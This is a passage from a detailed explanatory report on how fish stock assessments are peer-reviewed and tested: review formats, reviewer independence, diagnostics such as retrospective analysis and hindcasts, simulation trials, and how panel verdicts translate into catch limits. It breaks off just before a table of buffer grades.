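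| Format | Contact with the analysts | What reviewers can ask for | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | None | Nothing beyond the written material | Separate reports |
| Hybrid desk review | One webinar before the reviewers write their reports | Explanations | Separate reports |
| Review workshop | A week of meetings | Explanations, additional model runs and minor corrections | Panel summary and separate CIE reports |

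A reviewer may suspect that natural mortality (M) should be 0.4 instead of the 0.2 the analysts chose. In a desk review, she can write that they should have tried 0.4. In a hybrid review, she can ask them why they chose 0.2, but she can't contact them again after the webinar. A workshop is the only format in which she can ask for a run with 0.4, and she may see within a day or two whether it changes the result.

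SEDAR generally prefers not to use desk reviews for this reason. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Peer Review under the Marine Life Management Act* also recommends workshops for stock assessments because reviewers need to talk to one another and see additional analyses. But workshops take longer and cost more, so Michaels and Shivlani recommended saving panel meetings for complex or controversial science.

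SEDAR's rules allow a desk review when a project has fallen behind, when there is no money for a workshop, or when the assessment is simple enough. Delay is a questionable reason, because a project may be late due to problems with the data or model, and reviewers then have more need to question the analysts.

One weakness of workshops is that the analysts control much of the time. At the shrimp review, they were scheduled to present from Monday afternoon until late Wednesday morning, and the panel was to select its preferred models by the end of Wednesday. The reviewers could interrupt and ask for more model runs, but they had little time to form a view that didn't start from the analysts' account.

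### One report or several

A SEDAR workshop produces both a joint summary and individual reports. The chair compiles the summary, which the whole panel has to approve. Under the current rules the chair facilitates but does not review, whereas the older instructions let the chair do both. The CIE reviewers then write their own reports, and under their contract they don't have to reach a consensus.

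A joint summary is easier for a council's scientific committee to use, because it gives one answer to each question and the reviewers have had to respond to one another's objections. But a confident member can dominate the discussion, and reviewers may accept vague wording to finish on time. SEDAR once tried to guard against this by asking every reviewer to state whether the summary accurately reflected their views.

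Separate reports preserve disagreements and show how each reviewer reached a conclusion. For example, Powers wrote that his "prior (bias?)" favored a particular shape for the shrimp's growth curve, and explained why. A joint summary would probably have left that out. Separate reports can also show which concerns the reviewers share. Alaska Fisheries Science Center (2025) noted that all three CIE reviewers of the eastern Bering Sea pollock assessment had pointed out that the model did not account for fish caught by Russian boats. The analysts responded by planning runs in which the Russian catch equals 20 to 45 percent of the US catch. The reviewers' agreement is good evidence of a real problem, but it would be stronger evidence if they had never discussed the assessment with one another.

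When separate reports disagree, the agency under review may be the one that decides between them. In 2006, NOAA Fisheries had two sets of reviews of its opinion on how large water projects in California affected protected fish. Six scientists had written a consensus report for a state program, and CIE reviewers had written separate reports. The agency then asked five of its own scientists to evaluate both sets, as Lindley, Legault and colleagues (2006) explain in *NMFS Science Center Evaluation of the Peer Reviews*.

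SEDAR's combination of CIE reviewers and council appointees seems better than either group alone. However, only the CIE reviewers must write individual reports, so a council appointee's disagreement with the panel appears only if the joint summary includes it.

### Reviewers with ties to the work

Members of a council's scientific committee often sit on review panels and later help decide whether the council should use the same assessment. Federal guidelines allow this because the members know the region and can explain the review to their colleagues. They are subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as other reviewers and may not review their own work. In New England, the committee assigned a member to an April 2026 CIE review of a new modeling system for stock assessments, according to NEFMC's *2026 SSC work plan* (2026). The panel for the 2026 Chesapeake Bay blue crab assessment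 had three CIE reviewers and one member of the bay's own stock assessment committee, according to the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Summary Report of the Chesapeake Bay Blue Crab Stock Assessment Peer Review*.

The committee is supposed to check the model after the panel does, but a member who has already endorsed it on the panel is unlikely to look for reasons to reject it. The guidelines also tell the committee not to repeat the panel's technical review. It may disagree with the panel, but should then explain its reasons in a report. SEDAR limits the influence of these members by normally appointing three CIE reviewers and at most two from the council responsible for the stock. As a simple additional safeguard, members who served on the panel could answer the committee's questions but leave the decision to the others.

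In *Evaluation of the Pacific Fishery Management Council Stock Assessment Review Process*, Remington, Kilarski and colleagues (2026) found that some committee members on the West Coast said they felt pushed to consider the consequences for management, while some council members felt compelled to reopen scientific questions.

Scientists who work for the fishing industry raise a different problem, because they may have the best data on where and how boats fish. SEDAR lets industry and environmental representatives sit on data panels as full members. Industry representatives can advise as observers while the analysts build the model, but at the review workshop observers may speak only when the panel asks them a question. Someone who brings a survey to the data workshop can argue for using it but can't later judge the assessment that relies on it. This division is sensible as long as the data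 arrive early. Remington and colleagues heard complaints on the West Coast that fishers' data and knowledge usually arrived too late to affect the results.

The same concern applies to government scientists, who also contribute data. The shrimp panel included a council appointee from Louisiana's wildlife and fisheries department, which had submitted a paper on shrimp abundance for the assessment. If he had no part in the paper, the rule against reviewing one's own work wouldn't exclude him. But an industry scientist in the same position would probably face more questions about his employer.

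The small number of experts makes independence harder to achieve. Yan Jiao of Virginia Tech was one of the three CIE reviewers of Alaska pollock in 2025. That September, she was also on a four-person panel that reviewed six New England assessments (Camp, Collie and colleagues, 2025, *2025 September Management Track Peer Review Panel Report*). This was not improper, since the stocks and analysts were different. But in such a small field, people who review a colleague's model may expect that colleague to review theirs in a few years. They may also have learned the same methods and share the same blind spots. Conflict-of-interest rules are much better at detecting financial conflicts than either of these problems. Hiring reviewers from abroad makes reciprocal reviews less likely, but helps less with shared blind spots, because scientists in many countries use similar models.

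Finally, the agency under review often commissions and pays for the review. It can't choose the CIE's reviewers, but it helps write the questions and the list of required skills. For the shrimp review, the agency's contact was a branch chief at SEFSC, the science center that had done the assessment. Requiring reviewers to know the assessment's methods was reasonable, but it favored people who already used those methods and presumably thought well of them.

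CIE reviewers sometimes reject the agency's work. In 2011, NOAA Fisheries closed two fisheries in the western Aleutian Islands because it believed they were depriving endangered Steller sea lions of food. The state of Alaska and industry groups sued. *Independent Reviewers Shred Steller Sea Lion BiOp*, from the Alaskan broadcaster KUCB, reports that CIE reviewers later found the science behind the closures inadequate. That case concerned an endangered species rather than a catch limit, but the agency had hired the reviewers through the same program.

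Evaluations of the review process itself can have the same problem. The Pacific council commissioned Remington and colleagues' evaluation, which used focus groups with 36 people. Of these, 28 came from the council, its staff, its advisory bodies or NOAA Fisheries, and only one represented a nongovernmental organization. The finding that people regard the process as rigorous therefore largely reflects the opinion of those who run it or take part in it.

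### The southern bluefin tuna panel

In most of these cases, one agency builds a model and outsiders check it. But in the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, member countries' own scientists reached conflicting conclusions about the same stock.

Australia, Japan and New Zealand set up the commission in 1994 to manage a valuable and badly depleted stock. In the late 1990s, Japanese scientists thought the stock would probably recover even with larger catches, while Australian and New Zealand scientists thought recovery was unlikely. Much of the dispute was about areas where Japanese boats no longer fished. The scientists used the boats' catch rates to measure abundance, so they had no recent data from those areas. If those areas held as many tuna as the areas still being fished, the stock was in much better shape than if they were empty.

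The commission needed unanimity to set a catch limit, and after 1997 it couldn't reach it. Japan then started an experimental fishing program, on top of its normal quota, to collect the missing data. Australia and New Zealand objected that this was just more fishing, and took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In August 1999 the tribunal ordered the three countries to keep to their last agreed quotas, and to count any experimental catch against those quotas unless the others agreed otherwise. The judges said they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. A year later, an arbitration tribunal found it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order, so neither tribunal decided which assessment was right.

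The members then brought in independent chairs for their scientific meetings and a standing advisory panel of outside scientists. John Pope, who had devised the formula for reconstructing a cohort three decades earlier, was one of the first panelists. The panelists took part in the technical work, helped the national teams look for agreement and could give the commission their own views when the teams disagreed. This gave them a larger role than SEDAR's reviewers have, but it also made them less detached, because they helped develop the models on which they advised.

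The panel couldn't say how many tuna were in the areas without fishing, but it could help the teams agree on a common set of models that covered the competing assumptions, and then look for a rule for setting catches that worked reasonably well under all of them. The commission adopted such a rule in 2011. By comparison, the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific adopted a procedure for independent reviews several years ago, but its scientists were still due to discuss in 2026 how to make them routine, according to WCPFC's *22nd Regular Session of the Scientific Committee*.

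The southern bluefin panel had no power over quotas, which the governments still had to agree on unanimously. It also depended on the catch figures members reported. In 2006, a review of Japanese market data indicated that boats had been catching far more southern bluefin than the official figures showed, probably for many years. The scientists then had to run their models with several guesses about the true catch.

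## The tests a model has to pass

Before a panel meets, the assessment team usually runs standard tests, called diagnostics, on its model and gives the panel the results to study. *A cookbook for using model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments* (Carvalho, Winker and colleagues, 2021) puts the main tests in order and applies them to two real assessments, of shortfin mako sharks in the North Atlantic and of Pacific hake off the United States and Canada. ICES has separate guidance for its "category 1" stocks, which have a full model and forecast, and suggests that it may be useful for other benchmarks too.

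In *Good practices, trade-offs, and precautions for model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments*, Kapur, Ducharme-Barth and colleagues (2025) measured how often a wrong model passes each test. They simulated 96 histories of a fish stock, so they knew the true number of fish in each, and then fitted 16 models to each history. One model had the right assumptions, and the other 15 had mistakes in up to four of them: natural mortality (M), growth, the size at which boats catch the fish, and how well a depleted stock reproduces. Most of the mistakes were large enough to shift the estimate of the stock's final condition by about 10 percent.

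### Data checks

The panel reviews the data before the model. For fish ages, ICES asks whether there are persistent differences between the laboratories that read them, and whether readers have changed how they interpret the material over the years. It also asks whether growth and maturity have been stable or have a trend. The review produces recommended values with an estimate of their error. There is no pass mark, so the panel decides whether to keep, correct or drop a data series.

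These checks find inconsistencies, so they miss errors that everyone makes in the same way. For example, laboratories will agree if every one of them underestimates the age of old fish by a year, and catch records will look consistent if boats have always hidden a third of their catch.

### Convergence

To fit a model, a computer searches for the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Convergence tests check whether the search has finished. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the analyst should first look for parameters at the limits of their permitted range. The slope at the solution should be close to zero (they suggest 0.0001 or less), and the surface around it should curve upward in every direction, like the bottom of a bowl. A correlation above 0.95 between two parameters is a warning that the data may not be enough to estimate them separately.

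The search may still have stopped at a solution that fits better than those near it but is not the best overall. The analyst therefore restarts it many times from random points, which is known as jittering. The model fails if any restart finds a better fit. For hake, all 200 restarts converged and 196 of them returned to the original solution. For mako, 131 of the 200 never converged and 44 ended at or near the original solution. No restart found a better fit, so the mako model passed, but a reviewer could reasonably ask why about two-thirds of the searches did not converge.

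Convergence shows only that the analyst has found the best version of a given model, so a model with M set at 0.2 and another with M set at 0.4 can both pass. Even so, convergence was the strongest indicator of mistakes in the simulations by Kapur and colleagues. All the correct models converged, compared with 79 percent of those with four mistakes.

### Residuals

A residual is the difference between an observation and the model's value for it. Reviewers look at both the size and pattern of the residuals. For an index of abundance, a typical residual of up to about 30 percent counts as a reasonably precise fit. Carvalho and colleagues warn against using this figure alone, because a very noisy survey should have large residuals.

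The usual check on the pattern is the runs test, which counts unbroken sequences of positive or negative residuals. Suppose a survey has ten residuals, the first five positive and the last five negative. That makes two runs, when about six would be normal. Only 2 of the 252 ways to arrange five pluses and five minuses have so few, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance and the model probably has the trend wrong. A model fails if the probability of such an unusual pattern arising by chance is below 5 percent. In the mako assessment, one fleet's sharks were longer than the model predicted year after year between 2002 and 2011, and that series failed.

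Analysts can make residuals look better by adding parameters. For hake, Carvalho and colleagues removed the age data and let the number of young fish joining the stock each year vary freely. The typical residual for the survey fell from 34 percent to 0.3 percent. They took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model was reproducing the noise in the survey.

Age data cause another difficulty. *Model validation for compositional data in stock assessment models* (Trijoulet, Albertsen and colleagues, 2023) explains that analysts commonly calculate residuals by subtracting the prediction from the observation and dividing by the estimated standard deviation. But the proportions of fish at each age must add up to one, so if the proportion of three-year-olds is higher than expected, the proportion at some other age must be lower. The residuals therefore aren't independent, and a test that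 assumes they are can mislead.

In the simulations, the runs test hardly separated correct models from those with mistakes. It passed 97 percent of the correct models and failed at most about 10 percent of any group of models with mistakes. No model exceeded the 30 percent limit for typical residuals.

### Sensitivity runs and likelihood profiles

Sensitivity runs show how much the biomass, the reference points and the catch depend on an assumption. If raising natural mortality (M) from 0.2 to 0.4 barely changes the estimate, the panel does not need to settle the value of M. A large change in the estimate with almost no change in the fit is more worrying, because the panel then cannot use the data to choose between the values. There is no general threshold for how much change is too much. These runs also cover only the assumptions that someone thought to change, and usually change them one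 at a time.

In a more drastic version, the analyst drops the age and length data, assumes average reproduction every year, and checks whether the catches alone can explain the ups and downs of the survey index. This stripped-down model is called an age-structured production model. If it follows the index well, fishing is probably driving the stock, and the index contains information about the stock's actual size. For mako, it fitted the longest index less closely than the full model did (a typical residual of 20 percent instead of 11) and estimated a larger stock. That could mean that the full model is wrong, or that good and bad years for young fish matter more than fishing does. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

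A likelihood profile shows which data are responsible for an estimate. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values and refits the model at each. The parameter is usually the average number of young fish that would join the stock each year if there were no fishing, since this sets the scale of the population. The output is a curve for each data source, showing how much worse the fit becomes as the parameter moves away from the value that fits that source best. A flat curve means the source contains little information about the size of the stock. If two steep curves reach their lowest points at different values, the sources conflict.

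The mako profile had conflicts of this kind. The length data favored a much larger stock than the boats' catch rates did, and two of the catch-rate series disagreed with each other. The final estimate was a compromise among them. In the hake model, the age data and a penalty on unusual numbers of young fish pushed the estimate in opposite directions. The penalty's strength depended on a number the analysts had set themselves.

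A conflict between data sources doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Kapur and colleagues found that the age data disagreed with the other sources in every type of model they fitted, including the correct one.

### Retrospective analysis

In a retrospective analysis, the analyst removes the latest year of data, refits the model, and repeats this, usually five times, then compares the resulting estimates with the current one. Mohn's rho, the standard summary, is the average revision to the estimate when the analyst removes recent years. By a common rule of thumb, a model of a long-lived stock fails if its rho for biomass is below −0.15 or above 0.20. Rho was 0.06 for mako and −0.04 for hake.

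In Europe, reviewers often decide whether to accept a model based on this test, which gives it more weight than it deserves. A model that did not use new data would never revise its estimates and would pass easily. The Pacific council's guide for analysts, *So you ran an assessment model, more notes and best practices*, points out that the size of Mohn's rho is not related to the true bias. In the simulations, most of the models contained mistakes, but only 5 percent fell outside the limits.

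### The hindcast

The tests above compare a model with data it has already used or with its own earlier estimates. A hindcast compares it with observations the analyst withheld from it. *Validation of stock assessment methods* (Kell, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) argues that a hindcast is the only one of the usual tests that can validate a model. Analysts can remove a pattern in the residuals by adding parameters, and a retrospective pattern by making the model less responsive to data. Nobody can check the estimated biomass, but a survey index is an observation, so analysts can check a forecast against it.

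The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the most recent values of the index.
2. Refit the model to what is left.
3. Forecast the next value of the index, by multiplying the estimated biomass that the gear can catch by the catchability (the ratio of the index to that biomass).
4. Move the cutoff back by a year and repeat.

The analyst then needs a standard of comparison, because a small error is no achievement if the index hardly changes. The usual standard is a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. The score, known as the mean absolute scaled error, is

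score = mean of |observed − model forecast| / mean of |observed − previous observed|

Here is an example with five years of a survey:

| Year | Survey index | Model forecast | Error | Naive forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 110 | 104 | 6 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 90 | 98 | 8 | 110 | 20 |
| 4 | 95 | 96 | 1 | 90 | 5 |
| 5 | 105 | 101 | 4 | 95 | 10 |
| Mean | | | 4.75 | | 11.25 |

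The score is 4.75 / 11.25, or 0.42. A score below 1 means that the model forecasts more accurately than the naive method of repeating last year's number. Carvalho and colleagues use logarithms for abundance indices so that errors count in proportion to the index, which still gives 0.42 in this example.

The analyst has to choose how far ahead to forecast. Kell and colleagues used one year and three years, the latter because it is the typical gap between tuna assessments. For a three-year forecast, the naive baseline repeats the value from three years earlier.

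Testers also choose which data to withhold. Kell and colleagues removed only the boats' catch rates and left in the catches and length samples from the same years. This helps show which data mislead the model, but it makes the test easier than real forecasting, because a scientist advising on next year's catch has no length samples from next year. Carvalho and colleagues removed everything except the catches, which is closer to the real task.

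Kell and colleagues tried the hindcast on yellowfin tuna in the Indian Ocean, where boats take more than 400,000 tonnes a year. They compared three models:

- The full model behind the official assessment, with four regions, quarterly time steps, and data on catch rates, lengths and tagged fish.
- A simpler version that kept the ages and regions but didn't fit the length data.
- A much simpler model of total biomass, with no ages or regions.

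The second model forecast the catch rates best. The full model used the most data, but its forecasts became less precise and more biased the further ahead they went. The length samples were probably the cause, as they seem to have added more noise than information. When the scientists gave the length data almost no weight in the full model, its results became very similar to those of the simpler version. A panel can use this finding to identify which data need work. The retrospective test was less informative. With forecasts one year ahead, all three models were within the limits for stock size, and only the full model's fishing mortality fell outside them.

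The hindcast has weaknesses too. Naive forecasts do well on a steady index, which makes it harder for a model to outperform them. In the mako assessment, the model's forecasts missed one index by about 9 percent on average and scored 0.89. They missed a more erratic index by about 13 percent but got a better score, 0.76, because the naive forecast did badly there. Scores can also rest on very few observations. The hake model failed on its survey with a score of 1.07, but the survey mostly takes place every two years and the score came from four values.

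Forecasting an index well is also of little use if the index doesn't track the stock. Boats go where the remaining fish are, so their catch rates often hold steady while the stock shrinks. A model could forecast those catch rates very well and still miss the decline. And a hindcast over a stable period can't show how the model will perform once conditions change.

In the simulations by Kapur and colleagues, 66 percent of the correct models passed the hindcast, as did 54 percent of the models with all four mistakes. If a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to be correct or to have all four mistakes, a pass should raise her estimate of the probability that it is correct from 50 to 55 percent. A pass is very weak evidence that a model is correct, and the test also failed about a third of the correct models.

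Kapur and colleagues recommend looking at several tests together, and report that nearly all the models that failed more than one had mistakes. But 15 of every 16 models had mistakes by design, so a high share was to be expected. Their data were also much better than usual, with 100 years of unbiased surveys and samples. They advise against automatic pass marks for most of the tests, and think scientists still have to judge whether a model makes biological sense.

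### Simulations with a known answer

In the last kind of test, the analyst simulates a fish population, generates catch and survey data from it with realistic errors, and fits the model to those data. The simulated population follows the model's assumptions in a self-test and different ones in a cross-test, which shows how badly the model performs when its assumptions are wrong. The model fails if its estimates diverge from the known values of the simulated population. The test can't detect problems that the simulation leaves out.

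The most revealing trial of this kind appears in the National Research Council's *Improving Fish Stock Assessments* (1998). A committee simulated five stocks over 30 years and sent the data to scientists who did real assessments for the US government. Their methods ranged from a simple model of total catch and abundance to one with more than 400 parameters. The committee withheld the true values and deliberately broke common assumptions. Natural mortality varied from year to year between 0.18 and 0.27, the age readings contained errors, and boats became steadily better at finding fish.

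In the first three of the five data sets, boats began to catch younger fish in later years. The second also had 30 percent of the catch missing from the records. In the third, a new survey vessel caught twice as many fish as the old one from the same stock. The scientists knew that the vessel had changed, but not what difference it made. The fourth and fifth had none of these problems, and the fifth represented a recovering stock.

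One widely used program, Stock Synthesis, gave these results when the analyst used the survey as the index of abundance and set M at 0.2:

| Data set | True biomass (tonnes) | Estimate | True catch limit (tonnes) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Younger fish caught | 276 | 220 (−20%) | 23 | 25 (+9%) |
| 2. Missing catch | 346 | 240 (−31%) | 29 | 27 (−7%) |
| 3. New survey vessel | 903 | 1,610 (+78%) | 70 | 163 (+133%) |
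| 4. No added problems | 115 | 113 (−2%) | 13 | 10 (−23%) |
| 5. Recovering stock | 5,158 | 3,571 (−31%) | 737 | 447 (−39%) |

The catch limit follows from a standard fishing rate. For the third stock, a council that followed the estimate would have allowed more than twice the proper catch. All the models overestimated that stock's final biomass. When the analyst used the boats' catch rates instead of the survey, the program's estimate was almost three times the true value.

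Errors in the biomass estimates didn't correspond closely to errors in the catch limits. In the fourth data set, the biomass estimate was almost exactly right, but the catch limit was 23 percent too low. In the second, the biomass estimate was 31 percent too low, but other errors offset this and the catch limit was nearly right.

The committee then gave some analysts the correct average for M, 0.225. This usually helped. Of 45 estimates from Stock Synthesis, 28 became more accurate, 15 became less accurate and 2 stayed the same. But for the third stock, the biomass estimate in the table rose from 1,610 to 1,860 tonnes, further from the true 903, because the low value of M had offset part of another error. Correcting one assumption can therefore make an estimate worse, so panels have reason to review related assumptions together.

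Another analyst tried to estimate M from the first data set with a likelihood profile. The profile centered on 0.28, further from the true value than the 0.251 he had taken from a formula based on life span and growth. The committee thought this might be because he had assumed that the survey caught the oldest fish as easily as the middle-aged ones, when in fact it missed many of the oldest. Under that assumption, the model could account for the missing old fish only with a higher death rate.

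The trial was small. Each data set was a single random draw, the analysts had less time than in a real assessment, and they knew nothing about the species. It tested the analysts as well as their models, since different people used different methods.

*Simulation testing the robustness of stock assessment models to error* (Deroba, Butterworth and colleagues, 2015) describes a broader exercise with real stocks. Scientists from around the world fitted 30 models to data from 12 stocks, in 60 combinations. For most stocks, the models agreed fairly well on whether the stock had gone up or down, but not on how many fish there were.

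The organizers then used some of the fitted models to generate 100 artificial data sets each. In five of the seven self-tests, the model failed to recover its own population, and the errors were always in the most recent years, which the catch limit depends on. All five cross-tests also failed, four of them in the recent years. Deroba and colleagues judged the results by eye from graphs, so the exercise shows how often models went wrong but gives no average error. Some of the failures may have come from the simulator, which couldn't reproduce every feature of every model.

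Models of yellowtail flounder on Georges Bank, off New England, did especially badly. Fishing had decreased and survey catches had risen, but the share of older fish had not increased as expected. Different analysts explained this by letting natural mortality, the survey's catchability or some other quantity change over time, and each explanation led to a different history of the stock.

### Why a model can pass everything and still have the wrong level

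A survey index is the biomass multiplied by the catchability, and the model usually has to estimate both. Doubling the biomass estimate and halving the catchability estimate gives the same index. The catch data are meant to distinguish between such estimates, because taking 300 tonnes reduces a small stock by a larger percentage than a large one. But the size of the reduction also depends on how fast the stock replaces its losses.

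Suppose two models describe the same stock. The small-stock model has 1,000 tonnes of fish that grow by 20 percent a year before fishing, and the large-stock model has 2,000 tonnes that grow by 5 percent. Boats take 300 tonnes in the first year and 270 in the second:

| | Small stock | Large stock |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass at the start | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| After year 1 | 1,000 + 200 − 300 = 900 | 2,000 + 100 − 300 = 1,800 |
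| After year 2 | 900 + 180 − 270 = 810 | 1,800 + 90 − 270 = 1,620 |
| Catchability | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Survey index | 100, 90, 81 | 100, 90, 81 |

Both models fit the survey exactly, leaving no residuals. Their estimates never need revising, and they forecast the next value perfectly. As long as the catch keeps falling in step with the index, more survey data won't show which one is right. Yet to keep the stock at its level after year 1, managers could allow a catch of 180 tonnes if the small-stock model is right, but only 90 tonnes if the large-stock model is right.

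The models' predictions diverge when fishing changes sharply. If boats had caught nothing in year 2, the small-stock model would have predicted an index of 108 and the large-stock model one of 94.5. Even this 14 percent gap could be hidden by the error in a single survey. This helps explain why Kapur and colleagues found that many of the tests worked best for heavily fished stocks whose reproduction varied little. Careful, steady fishing produces the least informative data, which puts managers in an awkward position.

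Other data can narrow the range in a real assessment, and the level matters less for some decisions than for others. Deroba and colleagues point out that a model that overestimates biomass often underestimates fishing mortality, and the two errors may partly cancel in the catch advice. They suggest that future exercises test the advice itself, which seems right because managers use the advice.

### One model or several

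If several models pass, a panel can choose the best one or keep a group of them, called an ensemble, and average the results. The West Coast panels choose a single base model. Analysts then have to update only one model each year, the public can follow how it leads to the catch limit, and reviewers have time to examine it properly.

The main disadvantage of relying on one model is false confidence, because its confidence interval assumes that its structure is right. Deroba and colleagues thought that for some stocks the differences between models were at least as large as the uncertainty within any one of them, although they didn't compare the two formally. They recommend regularly showing managers both kinds of uncertainty.

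The National Research Council's results allow a rough comparison between averaging models and choosing one. For each of five data sets, the committee published three Stock Synthesis runs, one using the survey, one using the boats' catch rates and one using both. With M at 0.2, the average error in biomass was 32 percent for the survey alone, 64 percent for the catch rates alone and 30 percent for both. The mean of the three estimates was off by 41 percent on average, which was better than the catch rates alone but worse than either run that used the survey. In four of the five data sets, the true biomass lay outside the range of the three estimates. Three runs of one program are a poor ensemble, but many real ensembles also consist of variations on one model.

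Scientists disagree about how to weight the members of an ensemble. Kell and colleagues want to give more weight to models that forecast well. *Model weighting using cross validation and hindcasting*, a presentation for the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, also uses hindcasts but favors scoring them by likelihood, which requires a good estimate of how noisy the observations are. The commission for Atlantic tunas wants guidelines on selecting, rejecting and weighting models. Kell and Winker (2023) prepared an example for blue sharks, whose data sets often conflict, in *Model validation for the selection and weighting of stock assessment scenarios*. Kapur and colleagues urge caution about basing weights on any single test.

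The caution seems justified. In the example above, any hindcast would give the small-stock and large-stock models equal weights, and their average would describe a stock size that neither model supports. An ensemble is most useful when its members represent different explanations of the data and the panel uses them to look for a catch that is acceptable under each. The southern bluefin tuna scientists used their common set of models this way. For a stock without competing explanations, one well-examined model is probably a better use of the analysts' time.

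### Two panels at work

In 2022, an ICES group reviewed the assessments of three bottom-dwelling stocks around the Faroe Islands because of their retrospective patterns. According to ICES's *Interbenchmark protocol on Faroese demersal stocks (IBPFAR 2022)*, the group's first change improved the patterns but didn't fully remove them. The group then found and fixed other problems in the assessments, which also helped. It recommended the revised models for catch advice and recalculated the reference points.

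It also specified in advance that a model would fail if, once the 2022 data came in, its earlier estimates fell outside the 95 percent confidence interval of the latest assessment or its Mohn's rho values fell outside the ICES guidelines. It prepared a simpler method for each stock in case that happened. Setting the criteria in advance was sensible, because scientists who already know the new catch advice may find it harder to admit that the model has failed. But both criteria measure how stable the estimates are, so a model could pass both tests with estimates that are consistently too high or too low.

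The May 2025 review of eastern Bering Sea pollock dealt with the Russian catch missing from the model, a problem that these tests might never have revealed. The analysts gave the three CIE reviewers a discussion paper on the methods, the data and the main uncertainties. NOAA's *Eastern Bering Sea walleye pollock stock assessment* (2025) reprints that paper, along with later work for the regional council's review that September.

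If the missing catch is always the same share of the recorded catch, a model that estimates survey catchability can fit the data equally well without the missing catch. It estimates a smaller stock with the same fishing mortality, and the residuals, retrospective analysis and hindcast would all look the same. The reviewers noticed the gap because they knew that Russian boats fish for pollock too. The sensitivity runs the analysts planned in response can show how much the estimates depend on the Russian catch, but choosing between the runs requires information about what those boats caught.

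## What the verdict does to the catch limit

A review panel can accept a model, accept it with conditions, accept only the trend it shows, or reject it. Managers need a catch limit in every case, so each verdict leads to a different calculation:

| Verdict | How scientists calculate the catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Forecast from the model, often less an uncertainty buffer | Sablefish, US West Coast |
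| Accepted with conditions | The same, once the analysts have fixed the model or while it keeps passing agreed checks | Cod, Faroe Islands |
| Accepted for trends only | Previous advice, adjusted for the trend | Many smaller ICES stocks |
| Rejected | A simpler method, often a share of the biomass estimated from surveys | Witch flounder, New England |

### Verdicts on parts of an assessment

A panel can also accept one part of an assessment and reject another. Methot (2019), in *NOAA Fisheries Framework for Determining that Stock Status Determinations and Catch Specifications*, set out the US procedure, which the agency renewed in April 2026 with minor changes. The panel considers separately whether the assessment is good enough to answer each of these questions:

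- Is overfishing taking place?
- Is the stock overfished, or more likely than not to become so within two years?
- What catches do the forecasts support?
- Are any proposed changes to the reference points or catch rules technically sound?

The small-stock and large-stock models in the previous section show why a panel might split its verdict. They show exactly the same trend, but the sustainable catch is twice as high in one as in the other. A panel that can't choose between them can still accept the trend.

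ICES puts stocks with a usable trend but no accepted forecast in category 3, below the category 1 stocks. Under guidance from 2022, the advice for many category 3 stocks is

new advice = previous advice × r × f × b × m

Here r is the average of the last two values of a survey index divided by the average of the three before them. The factor f compares the length of the fish in the catch with the length expected under sustainable fishing. The factor b lowers the advised catch if the index falls below a trigger, and m is a fixed precautionary multiplier of 0.95 or 0.90, depending on how fast the species grows.

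Suppose the previous advice was 1,000 tonnes and the index went 100, 100, 100, 85, 75. Then r is 80/100, or 0.8. If f and b are both 1 and m is 0.95, the new advice is 760 tonnes. The formula does not use the size of the stock. If the previous advice was twice what the stock could support, the new advice carries over that error, and the formula corrects it only as the index falls or the fish get shorter.

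Conditional verdicts give analysts time to repair a model. Under the Pacific Fishery Management Council's draft rules for 2027–2028, an assessment goes to a supplemental review if the analysts can fix its problems in about four to six weeks. If they need longer, the assessment waits for another two-year cycle.

The 2025 catch limit for widow rockfish was 11,237 tonnes, and the Pacific Fishery Management Council was expecting a large cut. In November 2025, it asked for the supplemental review to include a gradual reduction, for example to 8,842 tonnes in 2027 (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2025). The default rule later gave a catch limit of 4,596 tonnes for 2027 and an overfishing limit of 4,916 tonnes. Because 8,842 tonnes exceeds both, the gradual reduction would need a different way of calculating the overfishing limit. The supplemental review was an opportunity to check the model,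 but it also became part of a negotiation about how quickly to cut the catch.

### Who has the last word

In the United States, NOAA Fisheries makes the final decision on both the science and the catch limit. After the panel meets, the analysts revise the assessment. The agency and the council's Scientific and Statistical Committee then check whether the analysts addressed the panel's recommendations, but the panel doesn't have to see the revised version.

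The committee then decides whether the information meets the legal standard and recommends the overfishing limit and the acceptable biological catch (ABC). If the panel found the assessment too weak to answer one of the four questions, the committee consults the agency and looks for other information, which should be peer-reviewed where feasible. If the committee disagrees with the panel or the findings are ambiguous, the agency consults the committee before finalizing the results.

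NOAA Fisheries enters the final results in a central database and locks the record, which signals that the results meet the standard. It also decides whether the stock is officially overfished, normally after the committee has discussed the assessment. Finally, it reviews the council's proposed catch limits and, by approving them, certifies that they rest on the best scientific information available.

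This gives the agency a lot of control over science that its own employees often produced. Methot adds that if a region follows its procedure correctly, the agency expects the result to meet the standard, so in practice the certification mostly checks whether everyone followed the procedure. The main outside constraint is the committee's acceptable biological catch (ABC).

Nobody produced a new assessment of Pacific sardine for the 2026–27 season, so the committee decided that the 2025 biomass estimate was still the best available. The committee kept the old overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes but applied the buffer for the least certain type of assessment, because it had no new information and sardines have a short generation time (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026).

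At ICES, the Advisory Committee makes the final decision on the science, but not on the catch limits. It can object when it is asked to approve the method, and again when it is asked to approve the advice produced with that method.

### How a grade becomes a number

On the US West Coast, the committee grades each accepted assessment, and the grade determines the buffer. Category 1 assessments have data on catches, ages and abundance. Category 2 assessments lack age data or have other important gaps. For Category 3 stocks, scientists derive the overfishing limit from past catches.

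Each grade has a value of σ (sigma), which measures how uncertain the overfishing limit is. The council chooses the risk of overfishing it will accept, known as P*. The ABC is then

ABC = overfishing limit × exp(σ·z)

where z is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability P*. For a risk of 0.45, z is about −0.126. The formula treats the true overfishing limit as lognormally distributed around the estimate, so there is a 45 percent chance that the ABC is above the true limit.

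The Pacific Fishery Management Council's September 2026 draft divides the first two categories into three grades each. For an overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes, the results are:

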